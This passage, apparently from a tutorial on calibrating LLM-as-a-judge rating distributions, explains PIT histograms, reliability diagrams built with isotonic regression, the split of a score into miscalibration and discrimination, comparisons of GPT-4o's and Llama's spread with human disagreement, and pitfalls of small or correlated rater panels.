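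With five bars, calibrated reports put 20% of the ratings in each. The judge that is certain of a 4 puts 55%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 30% in them, because every rating below 4 falls at 0, every 5 falls at 1, and only the 4s spread across the interval. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that a U shape like this often means the reports are too narrow, a hump may mean they are too wide, and a triangle often means they are biased. Extra weight near 0 means people gave lower ratings than the reports predicted.

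The PIT histogram also shows the error that the top-rating test misses. In the running example, the reported distribution (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40) gives bars of 33%, 10%, 17%, 20% and 20%.

"Narrow" and "wide" refer to spread along the rating scale, not to how uncertain a report looks. Suppose a judge gives every rating a probability of 20%. Each bar in the histogram is then the share of one rating. The histogram is U-shaped for the divisive responses (30%, 10%, 5%, 15%, 40%) and has a hump for the mediocre ones (10%, 10%, 35%, 35%, 10%). Together they give 20%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 25%, so much of the error cancels. *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013) notes that a flat histogram is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. Separate histograms for different kinds of prompts can reveal errors that cancel in the total. Even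 then, the judge that always reports the overall frequencies has a flat histogram for the whole test set, so the developer also needs a proper score.

### Reliability diagrams without arbitrary bins

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against reported probabilities, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Since a judge rarely reports the same probability twice, researchers usually group similar values into bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows that small changes in the number of bins can change the diagram substantially. For 92 daily rain forecasts in Niger, using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced very different diagrams.

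Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins. It assumes that events do not become less frequent as the reported probability rises, so it sorts the predictions by reported probability and merges neighboring groups wherever the observed frequency falls. If equal-sized groups with reports of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% have observed frequencies of 10%, 30%, 20% and 50%, the middle two merge at 25%. Because the method is for yes-or-no events, a judge on a five-point scale needs four diagrams, one for each cut point.

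Dimitriadis and colleagues also use the merged frequencies as corrected probabilities to split the score in a new way. *Miscalibration* is how much the score improves when the corrected probabilities replace the reports. *Discrimination* is how much better the corrected probabilities score than the overall frequency. For the judge with swapped reports, observed frequencies fall as the reports rise, so all the groups merge. The method gives a miscalibration of 0.135 and a discrimination of zero, whereas the older formula gives 0.180 and 0.045.

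The rain forecasts show why the split is useful. Always giving the overall frequency of rain would have scored 0.244, the uncertainty term. A leading weather center's forecast scored worse, at 0.266, with a miscalibration of 0.066 and a discrimination of 0.044. Another forecast scored 0.234, with a miscalibration of 0.022 and a discrimination of 0.032. But the weather center's forecast contained more information about rain and would have scored better after correction (0.200 against 0.212). Similarly, a judge with a poor score may be worth correcting instead of replacing.

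### How untrained judges' spread compares with human disagreement

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests a different property, whether judges' reported distributions are wider for responses that people disagree about. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, neither trained to predict distributions. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the standard deviation of the judge's distribution and that of the human ratings.

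On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human judgment, the correlations for GPT-4o ranged from 0.19 to 0.27. For Llama, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.24 when it scored the responses but were close to zero when it chose between them directly. The table shows the results for 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses that people rated on five qualities.

| Quality | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
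| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Small panels would keep correlations like these low even for an honest judge. If two random people rated each response in the imaginary test set above, the honest judge's rank correlation would be only about 0.20, because two people often agree by chance about a divisive response. The correlations for helpfulness, correctness and coherence may therefore reflect real information about disagreement, but those for complexity and verbosity show no sign of it.

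A correlation also doesn't show whether the amount of spread is right. Asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning first reduced the average standard deviation of its MT-Bench scores from about 0.9 to 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. The human judgments were the same in both cases, so at least one of these figures must misstate their spread.

GPT-4o's reports also rarely had two peaks. The researchers measured this as the probability they would have to add to leave a single peak, divided by the resulting total. The running example scores 0.375, while GPT-4o's reports on the nine-point scale averaged 0.012 or less. Reports on a 99-point scale had many more peaks, largely because the judges favored certain numbers. With reasoning, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each and the numbers next to them 0.2%.

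### Few, unrepresentative and correlated ratings

The cut-point checks can work with a single rating per response, because each rating is at or below a cut with exactly the true probability. Small panels bias many of the distances between reports and histograms, but they only add noise to the cut-point checks, which more responses can average out. Pooling responses shows whether the reports are right on average, but not whether any one report is honest. To check individual reports as well, a developer could have a hundred people rate a small subset of the test responses.

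The test ratings must also be separate from the training ratings. Resin and colleagues consider a forecast that repeats the histogram of a small sample, as an overfitted judge might. Its average report matches the true distribution, so it passes the test of averages. But when each sample contains three raters, the forecast assigns zero probability to a rating of 1 for 34% of the divisive responses, even though 30% of new raters would give that rating.

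None of these checks can detect an unrepresentative panel if the training and test ratings come from the same kind of people. Suppose a third of users belong to a group in which 60% would rate a response 1, compared with 15% of everyone else. Then 30% of all users would rate it 1. If only a tenth of the raters come from that group, the panel's share is 19.5%, and a judge that reports 19.5% will look perfectly calibrated. A developer who records which group each rater belongs to can weight the ratings to match the users and check calibration within each group.

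The rating task can also distort the shares. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences of opinion from careless mistakes and from the effect of making people choose one answer when several seem reasonable. If 30% of people think only yes is reasonable, 30% think only no is, and 40% accept either, the share who answer yes could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A judge calibrated to those answers partly reproduces how people choose when they accept both. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the one they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for this ambiguity.

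Correlated ratings mainly make the results look more certain than they are. Suppose ten people each rate 100 responses, and the correlation between two ratings by the same person is 0.1 because some people are stricter than others. The variance of an observed share is then 10.9 times as large (1 + 99 × 0.1) as it would be with independent ratings, so the thousand ratings are about as precise as 92 independent ones. For a true share of 40%, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 5.1 percentage points.

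Dimitriadis and colleagues add bands to their diagrams to show how far a calibrated model's results might stray from the diagonal by chance, but they warn that the bands assume independent or at least exchangeable cases. With only ten raters, a calibrated model could easily fall outside the bands. Resampling whole raters instead of individual ratings gives a more realistic range, although ten is a small number to resample. When several people rate each response, the developer should also resample whole responses.
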